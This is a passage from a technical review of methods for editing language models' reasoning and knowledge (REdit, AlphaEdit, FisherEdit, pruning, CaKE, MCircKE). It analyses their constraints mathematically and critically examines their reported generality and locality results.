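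In the earlier example with two weights, a mask of (0, 1) would let only the second weight change. If we ignore curvature and use a learning rate of 0.1, the loss on another modus tollens problem would fall by 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the edit would no longer harm performance on denying the antecedent.

Choosing the mask is difficult. In this example, each weight's role was known from the start, but in a language model the researcher would have to find it by tracing or impose it through training. Routing whole patterns would also require examples labelled by logical form, and ordinary training text doesn't have these labels. REdit needs similar labels, but only for a few hundred or a few thousand logic problems, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a location for each pattern.

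Gradient routing also masks only the backward pass, so it controls what each component learns, but every component still contributes when the model answers a question. If a trained model already uses the same MLP block for modus tollens and denying the antecedent, routing new examples elsewhere won't remove that dependence. Routing is therefore better suited to models that haven't yet learned these patterns than to the trained models that editors usually start with.

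## Protecting the abilities the model already has

Reshaping changes weights that other abilities also use, so it could damage the model before any edit begins. REdit limits this damage with two constraints, one on the model's answers and one on the direction of each training step. Both apply only during reshaping, so the ten LoRA steps that follow minimise the loss on the edited problem without any protection for other abilities. AlphaEdit instead constrains the edit itself, and pruning removes part of an update after training.

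### Keeping the answers the same

REdit's constraint on answers is a penalty that the training program adds to the contrastive loss:

L_pred = average over x in C of KL(f_ref(x) ‖ f_θ(x))

C is the set of problems the model answers correctly, f_ref is a frozen copy of the model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to measure output drift. The penalty is zero when the model and its frozen copy give every answer the same probability. Lei and colleagues give the penalty a weight of 0.1.

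The penalty rises when the probability of a correct answer falls, for example from 0.9 to 0.6, even if the model still gives that answer. Penalizing such drops helps preserve the margin that keeps a later edit from changing the answer. However, C contains only logic problems, so the penalty doesn't directly protect factual knowledge or other skills.

The choice of reference is a larger weakness. Lei and colleagues call the frozen copy a "pre-iteration snapshot", which most naturally means that the program makes a new copy before each of the 200 iterations. The model and its copy are then identical at the start of each iteration. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, show that the divergence and its gradient are zero at this point, and that for a small change in weights u, the divergence is about ½uᵀFu, where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's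 predictions are to its weights. The penalty therefore has no effect on the first of the five inner steps, and little effect on the next four if the steps are small.

Suppose the model initially gives a correct label a probability p of 0.9, and each iteration lowers the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.01. For simplicity, the table combines the two wrong labels into one.

| Iteration | Probability of the correct label | Divergence from the latest copy | Divergence from the original model |
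|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| 100 | 0.768 | 0.000009 | 0.059 |
| 200 | 0.549 | 0.000012 | 0.294 |

The penalty in each iteration is tiny, but by the end the model has almost lost the correct answer. This is a pessimistic case, because changes in different iterations could partly cancel out. A moving reference can also work in practice, as it did in the tests of Anchored Learning described earlier. But comparing the model with the original would limit the total drift and need no more memory, since the program already stores one frozen copy. If Lei and colleagues meant a single snapshot from before the first iteration, their penalty already makes this comparison.

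### Halving the harm of each step

The other constraint starts from the gradient g of the average prediction loss on the anchor problems, whose circuit the program is comparing with others. For any vector u, the part that lies along g is

Π_g(u) = [u·g / (g·g + ε)] g

where ε again prevents division by zero. If u is the gradient of the contrastive loss, the program replaces it with

Pu = u − ρΠ_g(u), so P = I − ρΠ_g

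A step at learning rate α then changes the protected loss by about −α(1 − ρ)(g·u). With ρ = 1, the step would stay in the null space of g, the set of directions that leave the protected loss unchanged to a first approximation. Lei and colleagues use a "soft" projection with ρ = 0.5, which halves the change compared with no projection.

For example, let g = (1, 1), u = (−3, 1) and α = 0.1. The part of u along g is (−1, −1), and subtracting half of it from u gives (−2.5, 1.5).

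| ρ | Gradient used | Change in protected loss | Change in contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−3, 1) | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | (−2.5, 1.5) | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | (−2, 2) | 0 | −0.8 |

Halving the harm reduces progress on the contrastive loss by only a tenth here, because most of u is perpendicular to g. But the formula also halves the benefit when a reshaping step would have lowered the protected loss. The program could avoid this by projecting only when g·u is negative.

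This projection protects less than freezing shared components, which blocks every change to them. It restricts each step along only one direction in a space of 3 billion dimensions. That direction comes from a few anchor problems that use one reasoning pattern, so the step can still harm other patterns. It can even raise the loss on one anchor problem if the loss on another falls by as much. Small harms can also add up over many steps, and the calculation ignores curvature.

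The choice of optimiser also matters because Adam rescales the step for each weight, which can undo the projection. If g is (1, 2), the gradient (2, −1) is perpendicular to it, so following that gradient does not change the protected loss to first order. Adam's first step would move both weights by about the same amount, as if the gradient were (1, −1). The dot product of (1, −1) with g is −1, so the protected loss would rise.

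### The printed algorithm

The algorithm that Lei and colleagues print doesn't match this description. It computes one gradient for the contrastive loss and KL penalty combined, builds the projector from that gradient, and then applies the projector to the same gradient. A vector lies entirely along itself, so the result is simply

Pg = g − 0.5g = 0.5g

This halves the learning rate without protecting any particular ability. In the example without the KL penalty, the gradient (−3, 1) would become (−1.5, 0.5). The protected loss would still rise, by 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the contrastive loss would fall by only 0.5 instead of 0.9. With ρ = 1, the model wouldn't change. If the inner loop used Adam, the projector would have almost no effect, because Adam cancels a constant factor in the gradient.

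The main text, by contrast, clearly defines g as the gradient of the prediction loss. The released code should show which version produced the results. The meaning of the test that removes the projection depends on which version was used.

### Removing one component at a time

Lei and colleagues ran REdit without each component in turn. The table gives the change from the full method in percentage points.

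| Component removed | Level 1 generality | Level 1 locality | Level 2 generality | Level 2 locality | Level 3 generality | Level 3 locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | −0.8 | −4.8 | −2.4 | −1.3 | −4.1 | −1.6 |
| KL penalty | −0.7 | −4.2 | −3.5 | −0.3 | −3.2 | −1.6 |
| Meta-learning | −1.2 | −3.6 | −2.3 | +0.6 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

They conclude that removing either protection does substantial harm, particularly to locality. This is true at Level 1, but at the other two levels the losses of locality are within the reported variation between runs, and removing a protection lowered generality more than locality.

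One reason may be that the generality score includes instances the model answered correctly before the edit. The KL penalty protects correct answers on all patterns, and the projection in the main text protects the loss on the anchor's own pattern. Both can therefore raise the score without helping the edit spread.

At Level 1, the three losses of locality add up to 12.6 points, more than REdit's 9.4-point lead over plain LoRA. The components must therefore depend on one another, so the improvement can't be divided into a separate share for each. A run with both protections removed would show whether one can compensate for the other.

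The first row is also ambiguous because of the mismatch in the algorithm. If the experiments used the printed version with ordinary gradient descent, removing the projection doubled the size of the reshaping steps. The loss of 4.8 points would then result from a higher learning rate, and lowering the rate could recover them without any projection.

### AlphaEdit

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, apply a stricter constraint, and they apply it to the edit. Like ROME, AlphaEdit treats a matrix W in an MLP block as a store that turns a key k into a value Wk. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys to protect, so their current values are V₀ = WK₀. An update Δ leaves all of these values unchanged if ΔK₀ = 0, because then

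(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀

To find such updates, Fang and colleagues take keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and calculate K₀K₀ᵀ, which is much smaller than K₀ and has the same null space. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of keys. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squares of the protected keys' components in that direction, so it is zero only if no protected key uses the direction. If the columns of Û are the unused directions, the projector

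P = ÛÛᵀ

keeps the part of a vector along those directions and discards the rest. Since PK₀ = 0, the update ΔP can't change any protected value, whatever Δ is.

The editor then looks for the Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

where K₁ and V₁ are the keys and desired values for the new facts, and K_p contains the keys from earlier edits. The first term makes the edit work, the second keeps it small, and the third protects previous edits. Writing R for V₁ − WK₁, the change still needed, the solution is

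ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

For a single edit with key k* and required change r, this reduces to

ΔP = r(Pk*)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk*‖²)

The edit therefore makes a fraction ‖Pk*‖² / (1 + ‖Pk*‖²) of the intended change for the edited key k*. For example, if keys have two features and the protected keys use only the first, P keeps only the second.

| Edited key | Part left after projection | Share of the required change |
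|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (0, 3) | 90% |
| (3, 1) | (0, 1) | 50% |
| (3, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 1% |

The more an edited key resembles the protected ones, the weaker the edit becomes. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes this as a drawback of the projection, which can limit edit success when the new key has a large component in the directions that existing keys use most.

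This could be a serious problem for logical patterns, whose keys near the end of the prompt are probably similar. Protecting one pattern would then remove much of the direction needed to correct another. Lei and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's limited generality to its constrained directions, but they don't say which keys they protected. If they kept the Wikipedia facts, the projection protected facts rather than other logical patterns, which would explain why AlphaEdit's locality was no better overall than ROME's.

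In their own tests, Fang and colleagues made 2,000 factual edits in batches of 100. The table shows percentages for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts. Specificity measures whether the model still prefers the right answer for similar subjects that the edit shouldn't affect.

| | Edit success | Success on paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
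| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit was much better than MEMIT on every measure, and its scores on six tests of general language ability held up over 3,000 edits, but its specificity fell by almost 22 points. AlphaEdit guarantees unchanged outputs only for the protected keys, which may not have included those for the similar subjects used to test specificity. The guarantee also requires a true null space.

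### Where the null space leaks

With 100,000 keys, there may be no unused direction at all. *LOKI* (2026), which proposes a way to do null-space editing without stored keys, points out that K₀K₀ᵀ can have an empty null space. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. This makes the protection approximate. If σ is the cut-off, the total squared change in the protected values can be as large as

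σ‖ΔP‖²

The leak depends on the update's size as well as its direction. An update of size 1 could cause a squared change of up to 0.01, and one of size 10 could cause a squared change of up to 1.

In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) measured this leak in Llama 3 8B by comparing the protected values before and after editing. The leak grew over 2,000 edits and was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no projection. AlphaEdit had dropped the penalty on changes to the protected values. To limit the leak, BetaEdit restores this penalty and also protects the keys of past edits. It recalculates the projector about every 1,000 edits. They report that BetaEdit still worked after 10,000 edits, when most other editors had failed.

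They also explain why protecting past edits helps to preserve general ability. If new edits keep adding to the same directions, the weights move further from their original values. Penalising changes to past edits discourages this. They prove that the penalty reduces the total change as long as successive edits don't pull in opposite directions. Doubling MEMIT's ordinary penalty also reduced the total change, but it lowered edit success.

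Yang and colleagues went further and questioned whether the projection does much at all. In Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above AlphaEdit's cut-off, so P was almost the identity matrix and left most updates nearly unchanged. They tested this in three ways:

- When they switched the projector off, edit success, success on paraphrases and specificity stayed about the same over most of the range of penalty strengths.
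- When they kept the projector and raised the weight on ‖ΔP‖² from 10⁻⁵ to 10, all three measures improved greatly.
- When they lowered the cut-off so that the projector removed more directions, specificity rose but the other two measures fell sharply.

This is good evidence that AlphaEdit's results come mainly from keeping the update small. If a few dozen directions mattered because most keys have large components along them, switching off the projector should have lowered specificity, and it didn't. But the comparison measured only edit quality, so the projector might still help preserve general ability.

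Their own method, FisherEdit, drops the projector and makes it more expensive to change important weights. Its penalty is

λ Σ F_ij Δ_ij²

where F_ij is the average squared gradient for a weight over 1,000 exam questions. If two weights in the same row have equal inputs and one has four times the importance, it moves a quarter as far. Averaged over the three measures on CounterFact, FisherEdit beat AlphaEdit by 1.1 to 2.4 points in three models. For reasoning editing, one could calculate F from logic problems that the model answers correctly, so that the penalty protects the weights those problems depend on.

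An independent replication is more favourable to AlphaEdit within its original limits. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same scores as the original paper for edit success, paraphrases and specificity in its three models. AlphaEdit also worked well in Qwen2.5-3B, the base version of the model that Lei and colleagues used, where edit success was 99.8% and specificity fell by only 4 points to 80.0%. In Phi-3 and Gemma-2, however, edit success was below 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma-2 fails because it normalises the MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a change in W no longer has the effect the formula assumes.

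They then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, edit success in all four models they tested was 48 to 49%, which is roughly chance level because the test only checks whether the model prefers the new answer to the old one. GPT-J recovered to 98% by the end. They can't explain this recovery, and it could be an error in the evaluation. In Llama 3 8B, the score on a broad exam benchmark fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, and the model became worse at judging which requests to refuse. This accumulation would matter to anyone who wanted to correct hundreds of logical patterns, but not to someone correcting only one.

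Other successors change the constraint. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates the projector after each edit so that later edits avoid the directions used by earlier ones. *AlphaEdit+* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) relaxes the null-space constraint when new knowledge conflicts with old knowledge. Such conflicts resemble those in a reasoning edit, where the correct answer to one pattern is the wrong answer to a similar one.

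*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) extends null-space editing to edits made by several users and then merged. It points out that a projector estimated from a finite sample of keys is only approximate.

### Pruning an update after training

An editor can also train without constraints and then undo the parts of the update that seem most harmful. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, do this by resetting most weights to their original values. They first tried keeping only the largest changes. In Llama 3 8B, undoing the smallest 90% of changes hardly affected accuracy on the new task, but the model's general abilities remained poor. Undoing more restored those abilities but lowered accuracy on the new task.

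They argue that a change does more damage if it is large compared with the original weight, so their rule gives each change the score

S = |ΔW| − m|ΔW| / |W|

where W is the original weight, ΔW is the change, and m is the average size of the weights in that matrix. The program keeps the changes with the highest scores. The formula is the same as |ΔW|(1 − m/|W|), which makes its effect easier to see. With m = 0.02:

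| Original weight | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 0.02 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | −0.002 |

A change to a weight of exactly average size scores zero, however large the change is, and changes to smaller weights score below zero. If the weights roughly follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are larger than average, so a program that keeps 10% of the changes would keep none of those to smaller weights. Huang and colleagues say that the rule keeps most of the large changes and replaces only a small subset, but this can be true only if most of the large changes made in training are to weights that were already large.

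The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B trained on RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. General ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| | Accuracy on RTE | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.9% | 62.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.0% | 14.0% |
| LoRA | 86.6% | 62.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, then pruning | 89.7% | 62.4% |

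Pruning restored all the abilities that fine-tuning had destroyed, without losing accuracy on the new task. Its advantage over LoRA was smaller, at 3 points on the new task, because LoRA caused no measurable forgetting here. Full fine-tuning also did unusually severe damage, reducing the programming score to zero, so a gentler training run would have left less to repair.

Huang and colleagues report that pruning also helps when LoRA causes forgetting, but they didn't test edits based on a single problem. Such a test would take little compute, because an editor could add the LoRA update to the weights, prune it to different degrees and measure generality and locality each time without retraining. But the pruning score uses no data, so it can't distinguish a weight that matters for denying the antecedent from one that matters for poetry.

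### Why lossless editing is out of reach

Even a perfect choice of update may be unable to leave everything else unchanged. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive a limit for ROME and the methods based on it. If an editor makes a series of edits with keys k_i, each changing its own value by δ_i, the value for an unrelated key k_j changes by

Σ p(k_i, k_j) δ_i, where p(k_i, k_j) = k_iᵀC⁻¹k_j / k_iᵀC⁻¹k_i

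The coefficient p is the same fraction that determined how far a ROME edit to France spread to other keys. It is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular after whitening, which rescales the space so that common features count for less. Lossless editing therefore requires every edited key to be perpendicular, after whitening, to every key the edit should not affect.

Geometry makes this impossible for a model that stores many facts. Keys in one MLP block of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct have 11,008 numbers, so at most 11,008 of them can be perpendicular to one another. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. This also explains AlphaEdit's missing null space, since 100,000 keys can easily use every available direction.

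Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair among 128 facts in GPT-J and models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. They found superposition in every layer of every model. Most values of p were close to zero, but a few were much larger. Keys were closer to perpendicular in larger models, so editing one fact in a larger model should affect other facts less.

They argue that interference builds up linearly until the model fails. If p were always 0.01 and every edit changed its value in the same direction, 2,000 edits would shift an unrelated value by 20 times the size of one edit. But the measured values of p average about zero, so many of the effects should cancel. If the signs were random, the typical shift would be about 0.45 times the size of one edit. The actual shift is probably between these two figures, because edits to related facts are likely to push in similar directions.

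The limit is also stricter than locality requires, because locality is measured only by whether answers change, and a small change in a value may leave the answer the same. For logical patterns, the few pairs with large p are likely to matter more than the many with small p, because two patterns with nearly identical wording may have nearly identical keys. One could measure p for every pair of ContextHub templates before any edit and test whether it predicts interference better than circuit distance does.

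## How far edits carry over to problems of the same form

Ideally, correcting a model's answer to one problem would also correct its answers to every other problem with the same logical form. The edits Lei and colleagues tested corrected only some of these other answers. REdit carried over better than the rival methods, but after an edit at Level 3 the model still answered 45% of the pattern's other instances wrongly.

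### REdit and its rivals

The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The figures for the unedited model are its accuracy.

| Method | Generality, Level 1 | Locality, Level 1 | Generality, Level 2 | Locality, Level 2 | Generality, Level 3 | Locality, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 60.7 | – | 53.2 | – | 45.1 | – |
| LoRA | 63.8 | 84.9 | 58.4 | 91.5 | 50.1 | 92.3 |
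| ROME | 67.8 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 93.1 | 51.5 | 94.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 | 87.0 | 58.8 | 93.3 | 54.2 | 92.2 |
| REdit | 74.1 | 94.3 | 64.8 | 94.3 | 55.0 | 94.4 |

REdit is clearly ahead at Level 1, where it beats the next-best editor in the table by 6.2 points on generality and 4.5 on locality. At Level 3, it beats AlphaEdit on generality by only 0.8 points, which is within the reported variation between runs, and it scores 0.2 points lower than ROME on locality.

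BIMT, the modular-training method, came close to REdit for generality, with 72.2% at Level 1 and 52.6% at Level 3, but its locality at those levels was only 61.5% and 52.3%. An edit that pushed the model towards one label on almost every problem could produce scores like these.

Lei and colleagues say that REdit improved on LoRA by up to 16.1% in generality and 12.2% in locality. The 16.1% is a relative gain, since generality at Level 1 rose by 10.3 points, or 16.1% of LoRA's score. The largest locality gain in the same table is 9.4 points, or 11.1% of LoRA's score, so the 12.2% doesn't follow from the published results.

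Compared with the unedited model, REdit reduced mistakes on other instances by 34% at Level 1, 25% at Level 2 and 18% at Level 3. LoRA reduced them by 8%, 11% and 9%.

Even with locality above 94%, an edit may break more answers than it fixes, because it can affect many other patterns. Suppose each pattern has 100 problems. At Level 1, REdit adds about 13 correct answers on the edited pattern. On each other pattern, it breaks 5.7% of about 61 correct answers, or 3.5. If Level 1 has six patterns, as the sample size implies, the other five lose about 17 correct answers in total. If Level 3 has 48 patterns, the edit adds 10 correct answers on the edited pattern and breaks about 119 across the other 47.

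The edit probably also corrects some mistakes on other patterns. Locality doesn't count these corrections, so the edit's overall effect could still be positive. Lei and colleagues could settle this by reporting the edited model's accuracy on all patterns together.

### A rule or a preferred answer?

The correct label never varies within a template, so some of the gain in generality could come from a preference for that label, such as False for modus tollens. REdit's high locality limits how much this could explain but doesn't rule it out. A preference for False would break only correct True and N/A answers. If the model's correct answers are spread evenly over the three labels, a locality of 94.3% would mean that the edit broke about 8.6% of the correct True and N/A answers. A mild preference could break that many and still correct a larger share of the mistakes on modus tollens, because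 a model is usually less confident when it is wrong.

Counting how often the edited model gives each label on other patterns would show whether it had learned to prefer False, and so would reversing the question. After an edit on "Has strong erosion shaped it?", the model should answer True more often to "Is it true that strong erosion has *not* shaped it?" if it learned modus tollens, and should do worse if it learned to prefer False.

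### Mathematics and dates

This shortcut is much less useful when the answers vary between problems. Lei and colleagues tested 600 problems from TemplateGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics that GPT-4 helped to create. Each template is a story with blanks for names, places and numbers. In one instance, a woman sells 238 air fryers in April and 119 in May, and the model must give the total, 357. Other instances have different numbers, so learning to answer "357" would not help with them.

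All the editors did worse on these problems than on logic. REdit had the best results, BIMT did badly on both measures, and ROME and AlphaEdit improved generality only slightly. Lei and colleagues show the scores in a chart without stating their values. The weak results for ROME and AlphaEdit make sense because both search for an internal value that produces the desired answer to the edited problem, and a value that produces "357" is of little use for a problem whose answer is 412.

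Each date question has six answer choices, which are blanks in the template, so the correct letter can presumably change between instances. The table gives results for dates in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and for logic in the smaller Gemma-3-1B-IT.

| Method | Generality, dates | Locality, dates | Generality, Gemma Level 1 | Locality, Gemma Level 1 | Generality, Gemma Level 3 | Locality, Gemma Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
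| Unedited model | 41.5 | – | 47.1 | – | 55.3 | – |
| LoRA | 44.2 | 87.6 | 64.8 | 76.3 | 62.0 | 87.0 |
| ROME | 49.5 | 91.2 | 57.3 | 76.5 | 59.5 | 88.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 50.8 | 89.2 | 69.4 | 76.3 | 62.3 | 87.3 |
| BIMT | 55.3 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 62.6 | 87.6 |
| REdit | 57.6 | 90.7 | 70.8 | 80.6 | 65.6 | 87.3 |

On date problems, REdit's generality was about 16 points above the unedited model's accuracy, a larger gain than at any level of logic in the same model. If the correct letter varies from problem to problem, the date results are stronger evidence than the logic results that an edit can transfer a method of reasoning and not only an answer.

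### A second model

In Gemma, REdit again had the highest generality at all three levels, but it improved locality less consistently. At Level 1, its locality was the best of any method but only 80.6%, so an edit broke almost one in five correct answers on other patterns. At Level 3, its locality was just 0.3 points above LoRA's and slightly below ROME's. If reshaping separated the circuits in Gemma as it did in Qwen, this gave other patterns almost no extra protection at Level 3.

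Lei and colleagues suggest that REdit works better on simpler tasks because their circuits are easier to reshape. REdit's lead over LoRA in generality does shrink from Level 1 to Level 3 in both models. However, the unedited Gemma model found Level 3 easier than Level 1, so difficulty for the model can't be the whole explanation. The number of patterns also changes between levels, which could affect how well reshaping works.

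### Improvement before the edit

Lei and colleagues found that reshaping modestly raised accuracy on logic problems at all three levels even without an edit, with the largest gain at Level 1. They show these gains, too, only in a chart. They suggest that reshaping suppresses noisy or mistaken circuits and keeps those the task needs.

REdit's generality score therefore combines the effect of reshaping with the effect of the edit. If reshaping alone had raised Level 1 accuracy from 60.7% to 66%, the edit would have added about 8 points, compared with 3.1 for LoRA on the original model. If reshaping had raised it to 71%, the edit would have added only 3.1 points, the same as LoRA. A 10-point gain from reshaping alone would be more than modest, so edits probably do carry over better after reshaping, but the improvement due to the edit is smaller than it appears in the main table.

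The comparison also gives REdit more information than the other methods. Its reshaping program calculates attributions using the probability of the correct label, so it needs labelled problems. With the published settings, it draws at least 2,400 of them over 200 iterations, counting repeats. LoRA, ROME and AlphaEdit learn the pattern from only the one corrected problem. A useful control would fine-tune the model in the ordinary way on the same labelled problems, then apply the same LoRA edit. If this worked as well as REdit, the benefit would come from training on logic problems rather than from separating circuits.

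### Patterns left out of reshaping

Lei and colleagues don't describe keeping any test problems out of reshaping for their main results, so some of the improvement could come from the model having already seen the problems. They address this with tests on patterns left out of reshaping. Generality and locality fell slightly as the share of patterns used for reshaping shrank from 80% to 20%, but both stayed higher than without reshaping.

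A general improvement at logic could explain this, though familiarity with particular patterns can't. If reshaping on denying the antecedent also made the model better at modus tollens, generality on modus tollens would be higher even if the edit carried over no further than before. Separating the two effects would require knowing the reshaped model's accuracy on the left-out patterns before any edit.

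The left-out patterns were still logic problems from the same benchmark, and Lei and colleagues don't report whether reshaping on logic helps with later edits to dates or mathematics. If an editor had to collect labelled problems and reshape the model again for each new subject, editing would lose much of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why an edit can carry over at all

Correcting a model's reasoning on one problem can improve its answers to problems about other subjects only if the model processes these problems partly in the same way. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found direct evidence of such shared processing in a much simpler task. The model saw three-word sequences of arbitrary words in which the third word repeated either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB), and had to complete a new sequence.

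Earlier researchers had found a three-stage circuit for this task. One group of attention heads converts the words into variables such as A and B, a second predicts the next variable, and a third retrieves the word that the variable stands for. Wessel ran a model on prompts with ten examples, copied the outputs of the second group into a run with only one example, and checked whether accuracy improved.

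Copying the signal for the ABA rule from one prompt to another raised Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on the rule from 60% to 83%, whether the two prompts used the same words or entirely different ones. The signal was therefore almost independent of the words. It depended more on them in the other two models, where copying from a prompt with different words gave 69% of the benefit of using the same words in Gemma 2-2B and 52% in Qwen 3-4B.

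If a model handled modus tollens in this way, changing the weights that produce or read the abstract signal would affect problems about medicine and geography alike. A signal that was only partly abstract would limit how far the edit carried over. This fits the incomplete generality that Lei and colleagues found but doesn't explain it, because Wessel didn't change any weights and studied a rule that the model picks up from the prompt, in a task that requires little more than copying the right word.

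The same experiments give a reason to worry about locality. Wessel copied the outputs of the same 16 heads in Gemma from a prompt that followed one of the two rules into a prompt with no examples. The model then repeated the first word in 56% of cases when the outputs came from an ABA prompt, and the second word in 73% when they came from an ABB prompt. The rule the model followed depended on what the heads wrote into the residual stream, not on which heads were involved. If logical patterns work this way too, circuits made of whole heads could look almost identical for two patterns that need different answers, and an edit to the shared heads could affect both.

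### A direction shared by many kinds of reasoning

There is also evidence of a much broader shared feature. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared questions that require reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, with questions that mainly require memory, such as the capital of a country. They found a direction in the residual stream by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's, much as ThinkEdit does with long and short reasoning.

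The direction separated the two groups in four model families and across subjects, languages and question formats. Position along it also tracked how much reasoning a question needed. GPT-4o rated this for each question in a broad exam benchmark, and its ratings had a rank correlation with position of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Hong and colleagues report that strengthening the direction while the model runs can improve its reasoning.

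Such a feature could help an edit spread between subjects, but the edit would also spread to other logical patterns. The feature could also explain why reshaping improves accuracy before any edit. The attributions used in reshaping compare an inference question with a recall question about the same premises, and Hong and colleagues used a similar contrast to find their direction. Reshaping may strengthen a general tendency to reason instead of recalling, which would help even on patterns it hadn't included. One could test this by measuring how far the model's activity on those patterns moves along the direction during reshaping.

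Zhao and colleagues looked for shared circuits more directly. They traced GPT-2 Large's circuits for 200 questions that require combining several facts, then compared all 19,900 pairs. The circuits overlapped substantially more than random sets of the same size. However, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks also overlap heavily between unrelated tasks, which weakens the evidence for a shared method of reasoning. A comparison with circuits for single-fact questions would help show how much of the overlap is due to combining facts.

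### Edited facts that the model can't use

An edit can also fail to carry over because the model doesn't use the new information in later steps. Yao and colleagues give the example of changing the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. An edited model may name the United Kingdom as his country but still say that his country's capital is Washington, D.C.

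To answer a question about the capital of a person's country, a model must first identify the country, usually in its early layers. In the middle layers, it passes the country to the last token, and later layers work out the capital. Yao and colleagues tested this account in Llama 3 8B using questions for which the model had learned both facts. When it answered correctly, they could detect the country at the last token in 68% of cases, starting at layer 13 of 32 on average. For facts that it failed to combine in any of the questions tested, they could detect the country in only 18% of cases, starting at layer 21 on average. By then there may be too few layers left to work out the capital.

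This explains why the best layer for an edit depends on where the fact comes in the chain. ROME changes an early layer. If the edited fact is about the country's capital, the model may not have identified the country until after that layer, in which case the edit has no effect. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on multi-step questions was 16.7% when ROME edited the fact needed first and 7.8% when it edited the fact needed second. WISE, an editor that adds weights in a late layer, did better on the second fact (67.4%) than on the first (49.9%).

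CaKE, the method of Yao and colleagues, trains the model to use the new fact at different steps of its reasoning. Suppose the edit changes a person's citizenship to Japanese. In one training problem, that person wears green and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green, so it needs the new fact at the last step. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page that mentions the person's country, so it needs the fact at the first step. The clothes and page numbers are invented so that the model doesn't learn any facts that appear in the test. The training uses LoRA to update the MLP blocks in every layer.

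MCircKE, Zhao and colleagues' method, usually trains only on the edited fact and updates only part of the model. It uses EAP-IG to trace a question that requires several facts, keeps the highest-scoring edges, and applies LoRA only to the components they connect. In GPT-2 Large, MCircKE answered 50.4% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 35.0% for CaKE, 24.1% for LoRA and 15.0% for ROME. CaKE was better at recalling the edited fact alone, scoring 71.7% to MCircKE's 64.9%.

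### Do the remedies work?

The two papers report very different results for the same methods on the same benchmark, MQuAKE-CF-3k-v2. The table shows percentage accuracy for 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. "Single facts" are questions that require only one step, and the papers measure them slightly differently.

| Method | Single facts, Yao and colleagues | Several steps, Yao and colleagues | Single facts, Zhao and colleagues | Several steps, Zhao and colleagues |
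|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 36.5 | 25.9 | 35.9 | 31.2 |
| ROME | 73.4 | 8.8 | 85.8 | 39.0 |
| CaKE | 90.3 | 63.1 | 84.5 | 35.4 |
| MCircKE | – | – | 87.9 | 46.2 |

In the first set of results, ROME clearly leaves the model largely unable to combine facts. If the model answered each step correctly 73.4% of the time and the steps were independent, it would get 29% of four-step questions right, but its accuracy on questions of all lengths was only 8.8%. In the second set, ROME does better than CaKE. Yao and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model, and the prompts or scoring may also have differed. The comparison between MCircKE and CaKE is more extensive on the GPT-2 models. On other models, MCircKE's advantage remains uncertain until someone tests both methods under the same conditions.

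MCircKE also benefits from tracing its circuit on a chained question built from the facts supplied with each test case. This gives the method advance information about the kind of chain the edited fact will be part of, although the tracing uses the old answer and not the new one. Someone correcting a fact in a deployed model may lack this information, because they wouldn't know which questions people would later ask.

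Zhao and colleagues tested whether the circuit matters by updating different parts of GPT-2 Large on 1,000 cases. Accuracy on multi-step questions was 67.7% when they updated the traced circuit, 39.3% for the whole model, 26.0% for all the MLP blocks, and 15.1% for an equal number of random edges. The first three results suggest that choosing the right attention heads helps the model use an edited fact.

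The last result is puzzling because circuits for this model normally contain 4,000 edges, and a random set of that size would touch nearly all of its 720 heads and 36 MLP blocks. Updating those components should have had an effect similar to updating the whole model. The random control may have differed in some other way, such as which weight matrices it changed within each component.

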